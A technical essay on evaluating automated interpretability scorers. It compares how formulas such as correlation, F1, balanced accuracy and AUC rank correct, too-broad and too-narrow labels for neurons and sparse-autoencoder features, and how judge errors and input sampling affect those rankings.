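"Pet" ties with "animal" on recall, and with both "dog" and "cat" on precision. Only on IoU does "pet", the correct label, rank first alone. The tie on recall affects a lot of published work. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that most crowdsourced studies show raters only the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, which amounts to measuring recall.

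### Results for 18 formulas

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran both tests on eight sets of real features. Four come from the output layers of two image classifiers and two versions of GPT-2. Each GPT-2 neuron predicts one of the 500 most common tokens. Two more sets come from a concept-bottleneck model and a group of linear probes, both trained on annotated bird pictures. The last two come from hidden layers of image classifiers. They also simulated ideal features, which are active exactly where the concept is present, at five activation frequencies from 0.499 to 0.0001.

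Several of the formulas need a definition:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the feature agree.
- AUC is the probability that $c$ is higher on a random active input than on a random inactive one, with ties counting half.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff on $c$ varies.
- Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks.
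- Cosine similarity is $a \cdot c$ divided by the lengths of the two vectors.
- WPMI compares how strongly the concept is present on active inputs with how common it is overall.
- MAD is the feature's mean activation where the concept is present minus its mean where it is absent.

An "inverse" formula swaps the roles of the feature and the concept. The table gives the percentage of features on which each score fell.

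| Formula | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, ideal | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | | | | |
| Correlation | 99.41 | 100 | 99.92 | 100 |
| Cosine | 99.45 | 100 | 99.26 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 95.61 | 100 | 99.46 | 100 |
| F1 | 93.68 | 100 | 99.82 | 100 |
| IoU | 93.62 | 100 | 99.81 | 100 |
| **Favour broad labels** | | | | |
| Recall | 98.66 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
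| Balanced accuracy | 98.65 | 100 | 53.67 | 60 |
| AUC | 94.96 | 100 | 59.18 | 60 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.83 | 100 | 60.26 | 43.64 |
| **Favour narrow labels** | | | | |
| Precision | 45.73 | 0 | 99.81 | 100 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.18 | 60 | 99.50 | 100 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.81 | 60 | 99.99 | 100 |
| MAD | 59.81 | 60 | 99.34 | 100 |
| **Fail both** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 23.79 | 60 | 70.37 | 69.68 |
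| Spearman | 64.05 | 67.20 | 49.21 | 44.08 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.04 | 100 | 59.81 | 19.68 |
| **Borderline** | | | | |
| WPMI | 95.89 | 100 | 58.84 | 100 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.15 | 100 | 95.58 | 89.54 |

Recall scores 0% on the extra-labels test because adding labels can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Randomly deleting labels leaves precision the same on average, because it removes the same share of true and false positives. On a real feature, a single random deletion moves precision slightly up or down by chance, which explains why its result, 45.73%, is close to 50%.

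The hidden neurons have no known meaning, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treated the class or superclass with the highest IoU as the correct concept. This gives IoU and F1 an unfair advantage on those two sets. Without those sets, F1's average on the missing-labels test drops from 93.68% to 91.6%, but F1 still passes.

The average also obscures a poor result on the output neurons of a classifier that recognises places, where F1 fell for only 56.77% of the neurons, probably because the activation threshold was too strict. Recall stays the same only if every active picture keeps its mark, which happened for 4.3% of these neurons, about the rate expected if each had four or five active pictures. If the threshold for F1 was equally strict, whether the score rose or fell would depend largely on chance. Correlation, which needs no threshold, fell for 99.14% of the same neurons.

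The bias towards narrow labels matters most for scorers that generate their own test inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on all dogs and its label is "black dogs". Generated pictures of black dogs all activate the neuron, and few random pictures contain a dog of any colour, so the label scores well even though it is too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports two scores of this kind, a neuron's mean activation on pictures generated from the label and the inverse AUC between those pictures and random ones. It also reports a correlation on real pictures, which can reveal that a label is too narrow.

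Two formulas with opposite weaknesses can also be combined, as F1 combines precision and recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy each fail one of the two tests, but their harmonic mean passes both.

### Why rare features defeat balanced accuracy

The failures depend mostly on how often a feature is active. Take an ideal feature with activation frequency $\gamma$. The correct label scores 1 under balanced accuracy. Doubling its marks at random gives, as shares of all inputs,

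$$TP = \gamma, \quad FP = \gamma, \quad FN = 0, \quad TN = 1 - 2\gamma$$

The hit rate on active inputs is still 1. The hit rate on inactive inputs is $(1-2\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, because the new marks are spread over all of the inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

so the score drops by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$. For a rare feature, this is about half the activation frequency. F1 drops to $2\gamma/(2\gamma+\gamma) = 2/3$ whatever the frequency, since true negatives do not enter into it. Correlation drops to

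$$\sqrt{\frac{1-2\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}}$$

which approaches 0.71 as the feature gets rarer. The table shows the drops on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Activation frequency | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.148 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.147 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.333 | 0.146 |

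Doubling the marks lowers balanced accuracy by less than 0.001 at any frequency below about 0.2%. The real features show the same pattern. Balanced accuracy scored 100% on the extra-labels test for both sets of bird concepts, each present in at least 5% of the pictures. It scored 23.98% on the image classifier whose classes each make up 0.1% of the pictures, and less than 10% on the two GPT-2 models. Many sparse-autoencoder latents are active on at most 0.002% of tokens, where the drop would be at most 0.00001.

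The limit of 0.001 for the smallest drop that counts is arbitrary and affects the percentages. With a limit of 0.0001, balanced accuracy scores 99.77% on the image classifier's output neurons, and with 0.01 it scores 3.76%. Correlation scores 99.92% with all three limits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore suggest a stricter definition, under which a formula passes only if its score drops by at least some fixed amount at every frequency. Balanced accuracy fails for any minimum, because its drop shrinks towards zero.

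### The Cyrillic labels under each formula

The invented Cyrillic feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, so $\gamma = 0.01$. "Non-Latin script" adds 1,000 wrong marks to the correct label, as many as the extra-labels test would add on average. "Russian text" removes 300 marks, somewhat fewer than the missing-labels test would remove. The correct label, "Cyrillic script", scores 1 under every formula in the table.

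| Formula | "non-Latin script" | "Russian text" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.824 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 0.85 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.998 |

With a perfect judge, balanced accuracy narrowly passes the test on this feature, scoring the correct label at 1 and the broad label at 0.995. But if the judge missed 11 of the 1,000 Cyrillic tokens when using the correct label, that label's score would fall to 0.9945, below the broad label's. The same 11 mistakes would lower the correct label's F1 from 1 to 0.994, still far above the broad label's 0.667.

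The choice of formula also determines which wrong label scores higher. Balanced accuracy ranks "non-Latin script" well above "Russian text", while F1 and correlation rank "Russian text" higher. A researcher who used balanced accuracy to compare two labelling methods would favour the one that writes broader labels.

### What top-and-random sampling does to correlation

Correlation passes both tests when the inputs are sampled uniformly, but OpenAI's simulation score uses top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng imitated this by drawing 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random. Deleting labels still affects such a sample, because many of the deleted labels belonged to strongly activating inputs. Added labels fall on inactive inputs, which for most features appear only in the random half.

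For an ideal feature, the extra marks cover a fraction $\gamma$ of all inputs. The probability that 25 random inputs include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-\gamma)^{25}$$

This simple calculation reproduces the simulated results closely for frequencies of 0.1 and below.

| Activation frequency | Chance of drawing an extra mark | Features whose score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 100% | 100% |
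| 0.1 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.01 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.001 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.25% | 0.1% |

In the Cyrillic example, the label "non-Latin script" has a correlation of 0.70 on the whole text, but 0.96 on a sample of 25 active and 25 inactive tokens if the sample contains exactly one deciding input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say that this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neurons with high simulation scores.

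*NeuronScope* (2026) defines its score as the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out data. Using held-out data prevents the labelling model from fitting its label to the test inputs, but the score is still reliable only if those inputs are a fair sample of all inputs or the scorer corrects for how it chose them.

In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues make this correction by weighting each input, as in the Cyrillic example. To reduce the random error of the estimated correlation, they sample inputs in proportion to the absolute value of the product of the standardised activation and a cheap model's standardised estimate of the concept.

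Weighting can't make up for deciding inputs that are missing from the sample. For the label "non-Latin script", with on-off activations and a perfect cheap model, this method would draw about 97% of its inputs from the Cyrillic tokens and 1% from the other non-Latin scripts, which are the deciding inputs. A sample of 90 inputs, the number they used per label, would contain no deciding input about 41% of the time.

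### Random marks and real concepts

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words into classes and subclasses, to answer the objection that no real label picks out a random half of the dogs, or all the dogs plus some random pictures. For 1,000 output neurons of an image classifier, they used the smallest superclass of the correct class instead of adding marks at random. For 400 neurons that stand for superclasses, they used the largest subclass instead of deleting marks at random.

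| Formula | Missing, random | Missing, WordNet | Extra, random | Extra, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.58 |
| AUPRC | 99.21 | 96.84 | 100 | 99.37 |
| F1 | 97.37 | 91.84 | 100 | 99.79 |
| Recall | 96.32 | 92.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 44.21 | 43.68 | 100 | 99.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.47 | 97.37 | 0 | 64.53 |
| AUC | 99.21 | 97.11 | 17.47 | 52.11 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 100 | 99.21 | 47.47 | 70.11 |

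They call the results "essentially identical". That is true of the verdicts, since no formula crosses the 90% line in either direction, but not of balanced accuracy, which goes from 0% to 64.53%.

The number of extra marks probably explains most of this jump. Random marks double the total number of marks, whereas a superclass of three equally common classes triples it. For an ideal feature with a frequency of 0.001, tripling lowers balanced accuracy by 0.001001, just enough to count. In a separate check on the same classifier, with superclass neurons included, balanced accuracy scored 23.98% when random marks doubled the total and 63.61% when they tripled it. So balanced accuracy detects a much too broad label more often than a slightly too broad one, though even the larger drops are tiny.

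Random deletion also differs from a real subclass in that it removes marks from strong and weak activations alike. Suppose the Cyrillic feature has an activation of 10 on Russian tokens and 1 on other Cyrillic tokens. The correct label, "Cyrillic script", then has a correlation of 0.87 with the feature, while the narrower "Russian text" has 0.998. Correlation scores the wrong label higher, even though it passes the missing-labels test. F1 with a threshold of zero still gives the correct label 1 and the narrower one 0.82.

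It is reasonable to call "Russian text" the better description of such a feature if the label is meant to predict activation strength, since it accounts for nearly all of the variation. But it is wrong on 300 inputs if the label is meant to identify which ones activate the feature. This reversal evidently didn't happen with the WordNet subclasses, where correlation scored 100%, but features with a wide range of activations, like the Arabic-script latent, may be more prone to it.

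### Judge errors, small samples and shifted activations

Both tests use exact concept vectors, so a formula that passes can still fail once a judge supplies the predictions. This is especially likely for rare features, because a small error rate on the many inactive inputs produces more false positives than there are true positives. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among crowdworkers, even for unambiguous concepts such as lizards.

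The next table applies different error rates to the Cyrillic counts, assuming the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on every token.

| Judge's error rate | Correlation, "Cyrillic script" | Correlation, "non-Latin script" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 13% | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.007 |

A 1% error rate lowers the correct label's score to what the broad label would get from a perfect judge. At 13%, the correct label still scores higher on average, but by so little that a different sample could easily reverse the order. Asking several raters about each input and combining their answers reduces the error rate but costs more.

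Small samples add error of their own. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a score from a random sample can be from its true value. For accuracy, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of sampled inputs. For IoU, $n$ counts only the inputs on which the concept is present or the feature is active. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, accuracy converged fastest of the five formulas they compared, both for an ordinary concept and for a rare one.

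The gap between the labels' scores matters as much as the error in those scores. A random sample of 1,000 tokens from the Cyrillic text contains about 20 tokens in a non-Latin script. With 95% probability, the error for "non-Latin script" is at most 0.043 under accuracy and 0.30 under IoU. The correct label scores higher by only 0.01 under accuracy, which is less than the error limit, and by 0.50 under IoU, which is more. Accuracy would need about 18,400 tokens to reduce its error limit to 0.01.

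Cosine similarity passes both tests but has a different weakness. It changes when one adds the same constant to all of a feature's activations, even though this does not affect which inputs activate the feature more than others and the next layer of the network can cancel the constant. Correlation does not change. If one adds 1 to every activation of the on-off Cyrillic feature, the label "any token" has a cosine similarity of 0.995, compared with 0.197 for "Cyrillic script" and 0.209 for "non-Latin script".

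Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found the same effect in the bird model. In their ranking test, which measures how well a formula picks out the correct labels among many, adding 1 to all activations cut cosine's result from 0.90 to 0.04. (These figures are from their table, but the paper's text gives a drop from 99.07% to 0.93%.) They recommend correlation instead of cosine.

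## Testing the whole scorer on correct and wrong labels

To test the whole scorer, a researcher runs it on known features with its real judge instead of exact annotations and compares the scores of correct and wrong labels.

### Setting up the run

1. Collect known features and set a few aside for choosing thresholds and prompts.
2. For each remaining feature, write the correct label and one near miss for each kind of error under test. Write every label in two or three wordings.
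3. Draw fresh inputs, meaning inputs that nobody used to verify the feature, write its labels or train its probe.
4. Give the judge one label at a time, with the same inputs for every label of a feature and no hint about which label is correct.
5. Average each label's score over its wordings, and record whether the correct label scored higher than each near miss.

The researcher writes down the formula, the threshold, the number of features and the rule for ties before the judge sees any input. Otherwise it would be easy to try several formulas and report the one that favours the correct labels. Chen preregistered the main analyses and their decision rules and marked the later additions as post hoc.

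Every label needs the same inputs because scores depend heavily on which examples the scorer draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this on about 250 sparse-autoencoder features per experiment in two language models, with Google's Gemini Flash as the judge. For simulation on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores. The features' true meanings were unknown, so the study shows how repeatable the scores are but not whether they are right.

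Suppose the draw adds variance $\sigma^2$ to each label's score. With separate draws, the difference between two labels has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ from this source. With a shared draw it has

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the draw's effects on the two scores. If $\rho = 0.9$, sharing the inputs removes nine tenths of this noise.

The extra wordings matter most for fuzzing. van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the labels and calculated the share of score variation that came from stable differences between features. In the two models, this share was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. If a fuzzing test uses a single wording per label, another wording could easily reverse a win.

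Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the scorer's usual inputs. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has GPT-4o-mini pick out the activating passages from a set of 14. Ten are random, two have the highest activations, and two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations. If deciding inputs for "non-Latin script" were as rare among passages as they are among tokens in the Cyrillic example, the ten random passages would include none about 90% of the time.

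Fuzzing has a similar gap. EleutherAI marked the right tokens in 50 of its fuzzing examples and the wrong ones in 20, but it took all 70 from passages in which the feature was active. A test of the "don't stop" feature would therefore never include a passage whose only "stop" is in "please stop".

If the correct label ties with a near miss on these inputs, the scorer has failed in normal use. A second run that adds inputs on which the two labels disagree shows whether the same judge and formula can do better. The researcher should report both results.

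### How meta-AUPRC works

Oikarinen and colleagues compared scoring formulas on known features with a measure called meta-AUPRC. They computed it as follows:

1. Make a pool of labels that includes the correct label of every feature.
2. Score every feature with every label in the pool. With 1,000 features and 1,000 labels, this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct.
3. Sort the pairs by score and move a cutoff down the list. At each cutoff, precision is the share of pairs above it that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct pairs that are above it.
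4. Compute the area under the curve of precision against recall.

The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one. A random order gives about 1 divided by the number of labels, or 0.001 in the example. (AUPRC is also the name of one of the formulas under test, where precision and recall refer to inputs instead of pairs.)

Meta-AUPRC compares labels across features as well as within them. For example, feature A's correct label might score 0.9 and its wrong label 0.7, while feature B's score 0.6 and 0.4. Ranked by score, the labels are correct, wrong, correct, wrong. Precision is 1 at the first correct label and 2/3 at the second, and their average gives a meta-AUPRC of 0.83. The correct label scores higher than the wrong one on both features, but the result is below 1 because A's wrong label scores higher than B's correct one. This matters when keeping every label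 above a fixed cutoff, but not when choosing between two labels for one feature.

### Results in ten settings

Oikarinen and colleagues ran this comparison in ten settings. Four use an image classifier with 1,000 classes, two a classifier of places, and two the bird concepts, once with concept-bottleneck neurons and once with linear probes. The other two use output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. (One caption in the paper says eight settings, but the appendix lists ten, and their results average to the published figures.)

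In the GPT-2 settings, the language model is the network under study, and the concept vector comes directly from the text. Three settings (two on the 1,000-class classifier and one on the places classifier) take the concept vector from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture. The remaining five use the datasets' own annotations. No setting uses a language model as the judge.

The first column of numbers below is the average over all ten settings. The other columns show three of the settings on the 1,000-class classifier. In the last two, Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 superclasses to both the features and the labels.

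| Formula | Average | Classes only, annotations | With superclasses, annotations | With superclasses, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 | 0.7027 |
| Cosine | 0.8666 | 0.9998 | 0.9037 | 0.6948 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 | 0.9989 | 0.8839 | 0.7511 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 | 0.6992 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.7979 | 0.9989 | 0.7463 | 0.6158 |
| Recall | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 | 0.5758 |
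| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.6606 | 0.9993 | 0.4365 | 0.4906 |

F1 and IoU share a row because they always rank the pairs in the same order. Correlation has the best average, but top-and-random sampling lowers it by more than 0.2.

The three SigLIP settings come closest to testing a whole scorer, and each has a counterpart with exact annotations for the same neurons. Replacing the exact annotations with SigLIP lowers the result for correlation by 0.03 when the pool contains only the 1,000 classes, but by 0.24 when it also contains superclasses. On the places classifier, the drop is 0.14. So the judge's errors lower the result most when the pool contains labels close to the correct one.

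The best formula also changes, with AUPRC first and correlation second in all three SigLIP settings. This is probably because AUPRC depends on the order of SigLIP's ratings, not their exact values. AUPRC might therefore also suit language-model judges, if the scorer records the judge's confidence. Paulo and colleagues suggest reading this confidence from the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible answers, which would also produce fewer ties than yes-or-no answers alone.

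Recall, by contrast, rises from 0.08 with exact annotations to 0.58 with SigLIP. Under exact annotations, the broader labels tie with the correct one, as "animal" did with "pet". SigLIP rates each label separately and probably gives some of the broader ones lower ratings, which breaks the ties. Testing recall only with SigLIP could therefore hide how badly the formula handles broad labels.

A low result can come from an imperfect fit between the label and the feature rather than a flaw in the scorer. For the same 112 bird concepts, even correlation reached only 0.4683 on the linear probes, compared with 0.8883 on the concept-bottleneck neurons. The probes detected their concepts with about 90% accuracy and the neurons with about 97%, so the "correct" labels fit the probes less well.

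### How unrelated labels inflate the result

When the pool contained only the 1,000 classes, 14 of the 17 formulas scored above 0.99. Recall was among them despite its bias towards broad labels, because no class contains another and so the pool had no labels that were too broad. Once the pool included superclasses, recall fell to 0.0832, about the score expected if eleven wrong labels tied with each correct one.

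The GPT-2 results are misleading for the same reason. Each label in that pool is a single token, and no token is broader or narrower than another. Balanced accuracy reached 0.9842 on GPT-2 small and 0.9973 on GPT-2 XL, higher than F1 on both. But on neurons from the same layers, it detected a doubling of the correct label's marks less than 10% of the time.

Adding a few near misses to a large pool doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 100 features and 1,000 labels, and only ten of the features have a near miss in the pool. The scorer gives all 100 correct pairs and those ten near misses a score of 1, and every other pair a lower score. Of the 110 pairs tied at the top, 100 are correct, so meta-AUPRC is 0.91, although the scorer failed on every near miss.

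### The near-miss win rate

A researcher can avoid this by counting near misses separately. For each kind of error $e$, the win rate is the share of features whose correct label scores higher than the near miss of that kind:

$$W_e = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{k=1}^{n_e} \mathbf{1}\big[s(a_k, \hat c_k^{\,*}) > s(a_k, \hat c_{k,e}')\big]$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of features with such a near miss, and $\hat c_k^{\,*}$ and $\hat c_{k,e}'$ are the judge's predictions from the correct label and the near miss. The bracket is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie. Reporting ties separately helps because a scorer that ties on most features probably needs different inputs, while one that often scores the wrong label higher has a more serious problem.

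The results should show each kind of error separately. If the correct label wins on 45 of 50 features against narrow near misses and 25 of 50 against broad ones, the combined rate of 70% hides the difference. Without ties, a scorer that chose at random would also win half the time, so 25 wins out of 50 is no evidence that the scorer can tell the correct label from a broad one.

Fifty features still leave a lot of uncertainty. With $n$ features and an observed win rate $\hat p$, the Wilson method gives the approximate 95% interval

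$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 45 wins in 50, the interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. The table shows how it narrows with more features at the same win rate.

| Wins | Features | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 45 | 50 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| 90 | 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 180 | 200 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

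Dividing 50 features among five kinds of error would leave ten for each. That is too few for a precise estimate, since nine wins out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 60%. It is better to give each feature a near-miss label for every kind of error it allows. However, 200 comparisons on 50 features provide less information than 200 comparisons on 200 features, because one feature that the judge handles badly may cause several losses.

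Two scorers that ran on the same features should be compared feature by feature. If one wins on 45 of 50 features and the other on 40, only the features where their results differ help show which scorer is better. Suppose there are five of these and the first scorer wins on all of them. Two equally good scorers would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time, so a gap of ten percentage points is weak evidence at this sample size.

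### CoSy's check on output neurons

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, checked a complete scorer for vision neurons on known features. CoSy gives the label to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and records the neuron's activations on the generated pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs. It then calculates two scores:

- AUC here is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control picture. (This is the formula that Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC.)
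- MAD is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation on the control pictures.

Kopf and colleagues took 50 output neurons from each of four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They scored two labels for each neuron, its own class name and the name of a randomly chosen class.

| Classifier | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
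|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Both scores separate true labels from random ones by a wide margin, which is good evidence that the generated pictures show what the labels describe and that the networks respond to those pictures. The results don't show how CoSy would score labels that are wrong but close to the true one. Kopf and colleagues also report averages, not the number of neurons for which the true label scored better than the random one.

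An invented case suggests that AUC could do poorly on broad labels. Suppose a "goldfish" neuron gets the label "fish", and one generated picture in five shows a goldfish. If goldfish activate the neuron more than any control picture does, and other fish activate it more than 95% of the control pictures, the AUC is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.96$$

This is only slightly below the true labels' average score. A narrow label might not lose anything, as in the earlier "black dogs" example.

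The two scores also diverge when Kopf and colleagues apply them to hidden neurons, whose meaning is unknown. They compared labels from two methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, on four convolutional networks. INVERT had the higher AUC on three of the networks and tied on the fourth, but CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD on all four. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so that comparison may favour it. Both scores passed the check with random labels so easily that the check doesn't help a user choose between them here. Testing them on near-miss labels for the output neurons would give a better indication.

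### Language-model judges on known features

The SigLIP settings and CoSy both involve images. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that ran simulation, detection or fuzzing with a language-model judge on known features and reported how often the correct label beat labels that were too broad, too narrow or missing an exception. The search was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

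Some published work has done part of this test. FIND's three-way choice test used language models to judge known functions, but its distractors were random. Zhang and Wang's matched wrong labels for synthetic features concern activation strength, not breadth. Chen's comparison of real and shuffled labels used ordinary sparse-autoencoder features, whose real labels might be wrong. In that study, real labels scored 0.331 with the commercial judge and 0.194 with an open model of 8 billion parameters, which gave shuffled labels 0.019. Both judges evidently used the labels, but their scores for real labels differed so much that a cutoff chosen for one judge would not work for the other.

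A result in *Automating interpretability with agents* shows why the missing test matters. Interpretability researchers labelled sparse-autoencoder features by hand, with tools for trying out prompts and changing the features' activations. Their labels scored 58%, compared with 82% for an automated agent and 84% for Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software. The write-up presents this as weak evidence that poor features, rather than poor labels, limit the scores.

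That explanation accounts for why all methods share a ceiling, but not for why the experts did so much worse than the software. The experts may simply have written worse labels, or the score may favour the kind of label that Delphi writes. One possible reason is that Delphi is given examples much like the ones in the test, while an expert who changes a feature's activation may describe its effect on the output. On known features, the researchers could have compared the experts' labels with the correct ones and checked whether the score penalised accurate descriptions.

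Such a run would be fairly small. With 50 features, five labels for each, three wordings per label and 100 test passages, the judge would make 75,000 yes-or-no decisions. Putting five passages in each detection prompt, as Paulo and colleagues do, would require 15,000 prompts. Most of the work would go into verifying the features and finding the deciding inputs.

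## Finding the cause when a wrong label scores as well as the right one

When a near-miss label ties with the correct one, a researcher can't tell from the scores which part of the scorer is at fault. Kim and colleagues have a similar problem with ordinary features, where a low score can come from a bad feature or a bad label. To find the cause, they compare labels from three language models, assuming that labels the models agree on are more reliable. They concede that the models may share a bias. If all three wrote "football positions" for a tight-end feature, comparing their labels would not expose the error. On a known feature, a rule gives the right prediction for every input, so the researcher doesn't need the models to agree.

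### Replacing one part at a time

Oikarinen and colleagues divide an evaluation into four parts: the formula, the source of the concept vector (here, the judge), the test inputs, and the unit of comparison, such as a token or a whole passage. If the unit stays the same, a researcher can replace the other three in turn:

1. Replace the judge with the exact rule. A program or human annotations supply the predictions that each label implies on the same inputs.
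2. Replace the sampled inputs with the full dataset. This costs little, because the exact rule needs no language model.
3. Replace the formula with one that passes the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, such as F1.

The researcher recomputes both labels' scores after each step and looks for the one at which the correct label pulls ahead.

For the invented Cyrillic feature, suppose the judge accepts 90% of the tokens that fit a label and 2% of those that don't. The scorer computes balanced accuracy on 50 active tokens and 50 random inactive ones. The table gives each label's average score over many such samples.

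| Scorer | "Cyrillic script" | "non-Latin script" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.004 |
| Exact rule, same sample | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Exact rule, full text | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Exact rule, full text, F1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The original scorer is close to useless for choosing between these labels. If the judge's mistakes under the two labels are independent, the correct label scores higher in only about half of the samples and lower in nearly four in ten. The exact rule doesn't solve the problem, because about 60% of the samples contain no deciding input, and both labels then score 1. On the full text, the correct label always scores higher, but only narrowly, and only the last step produces a wide gap.

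This leaves it unclear whether the inputs or the formula caused the near tie. To find out, the researcher returns to the original scorer and changes one part at a time. With F1 in place of balanced accuracy, the same sample gives scores of about 0.938 and 0.933, so changing the formula alone does not remove the near tie. The researcher then restores balanced accuracy and draws half of the inactive tokens from the other non-Latin scripts and the rest at random from all inactive tokens. The scores are now 0.940 and 0.718. The inputs caused the near tie, because the same judge and formula separate the labels easily once the sample contains enough deciding inputs.

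### How much a better judge would help

A short calculation explains these results. Let $h$ be the share of fitting tokens that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of other tokens that it wrongly accepts. Let $q$ be the share of the inactive test tokens that are deciding inputs for the broad label. The balanced accuracies are

$$s_{\text{correct}} = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad s_{\text{broad}} = \frac{h + (1-f) - q(h-f)}{2}$$

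so the gap is

$$s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{broad}} = \frac{q(h-f)}{2}$$

With random inactive tokens, $q$ is 1/99. The new sample raises $q$ to 0.505, which makes the gap 50 times as wide. A perfect judge would raise $h-f$ from 0.88 to 1, which would widen the gap by only 14%.

In other cases, the judge can be the cause. Suppose it applies "Cyrillic script" to any foreign writing system and accepts 90% of Greek and Chinese tokens under both labels. Both labels then score 0.718 on the new sample, but under the exact rule they score 1.000 and 0.747. Since the exact rule separates the labels on the same inputs, the researcher should read the judge's answers on the deciding inputs and try a clearer wording.

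A judge can also lower both scores without changing their order. With the original judge, F1 on the full text is 0.464 for "Cyrillic script" and 0.378 for "non-Latin script". The correct label still scores higher, but a user who discarded every label below 0.5 would lose it.

### Changing the inputs on real features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much the choice of inactive inputs affects detection in real models. The experiment used 100 randomly chosen latents from each of eight language models. One language model wrote the labels, and another judged them twice, first against random inactive passages and then against inactive passages that activated a latent with a similar direction. Both rounds used the same formula.

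When harder passages replaced the random ones, the average AUC fell on all eight models, from 0.753 to 0.677 on GPT-2 and from 0.833 to 0.675 on Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma 2 9B, the standard autoencoder scored higher than a modified version with random passages (0.833 against 0.801), but with the harder ones their scores were too close to favour either (0.675 against 0.680). Most of the standard autoencoder's lead therefore depended on easy inputs.

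Nobody knows what these latents mean, so the lower scores could come from labels that are too broad or from a judge that makes more mistakes on similar passages. On known features, the exact rule would distinguish the two causes.

A different random draw of inputs can change the result, even if the inputs are no harder. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated the draw of activating examples, stable differences between features accounted for at most 35% of the variation in scores under simulation, detection or fuzzing. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance. The average scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss this. If different draws give different labels the higher score, the researcher needs more inputs before looking for a fault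 in the judge.

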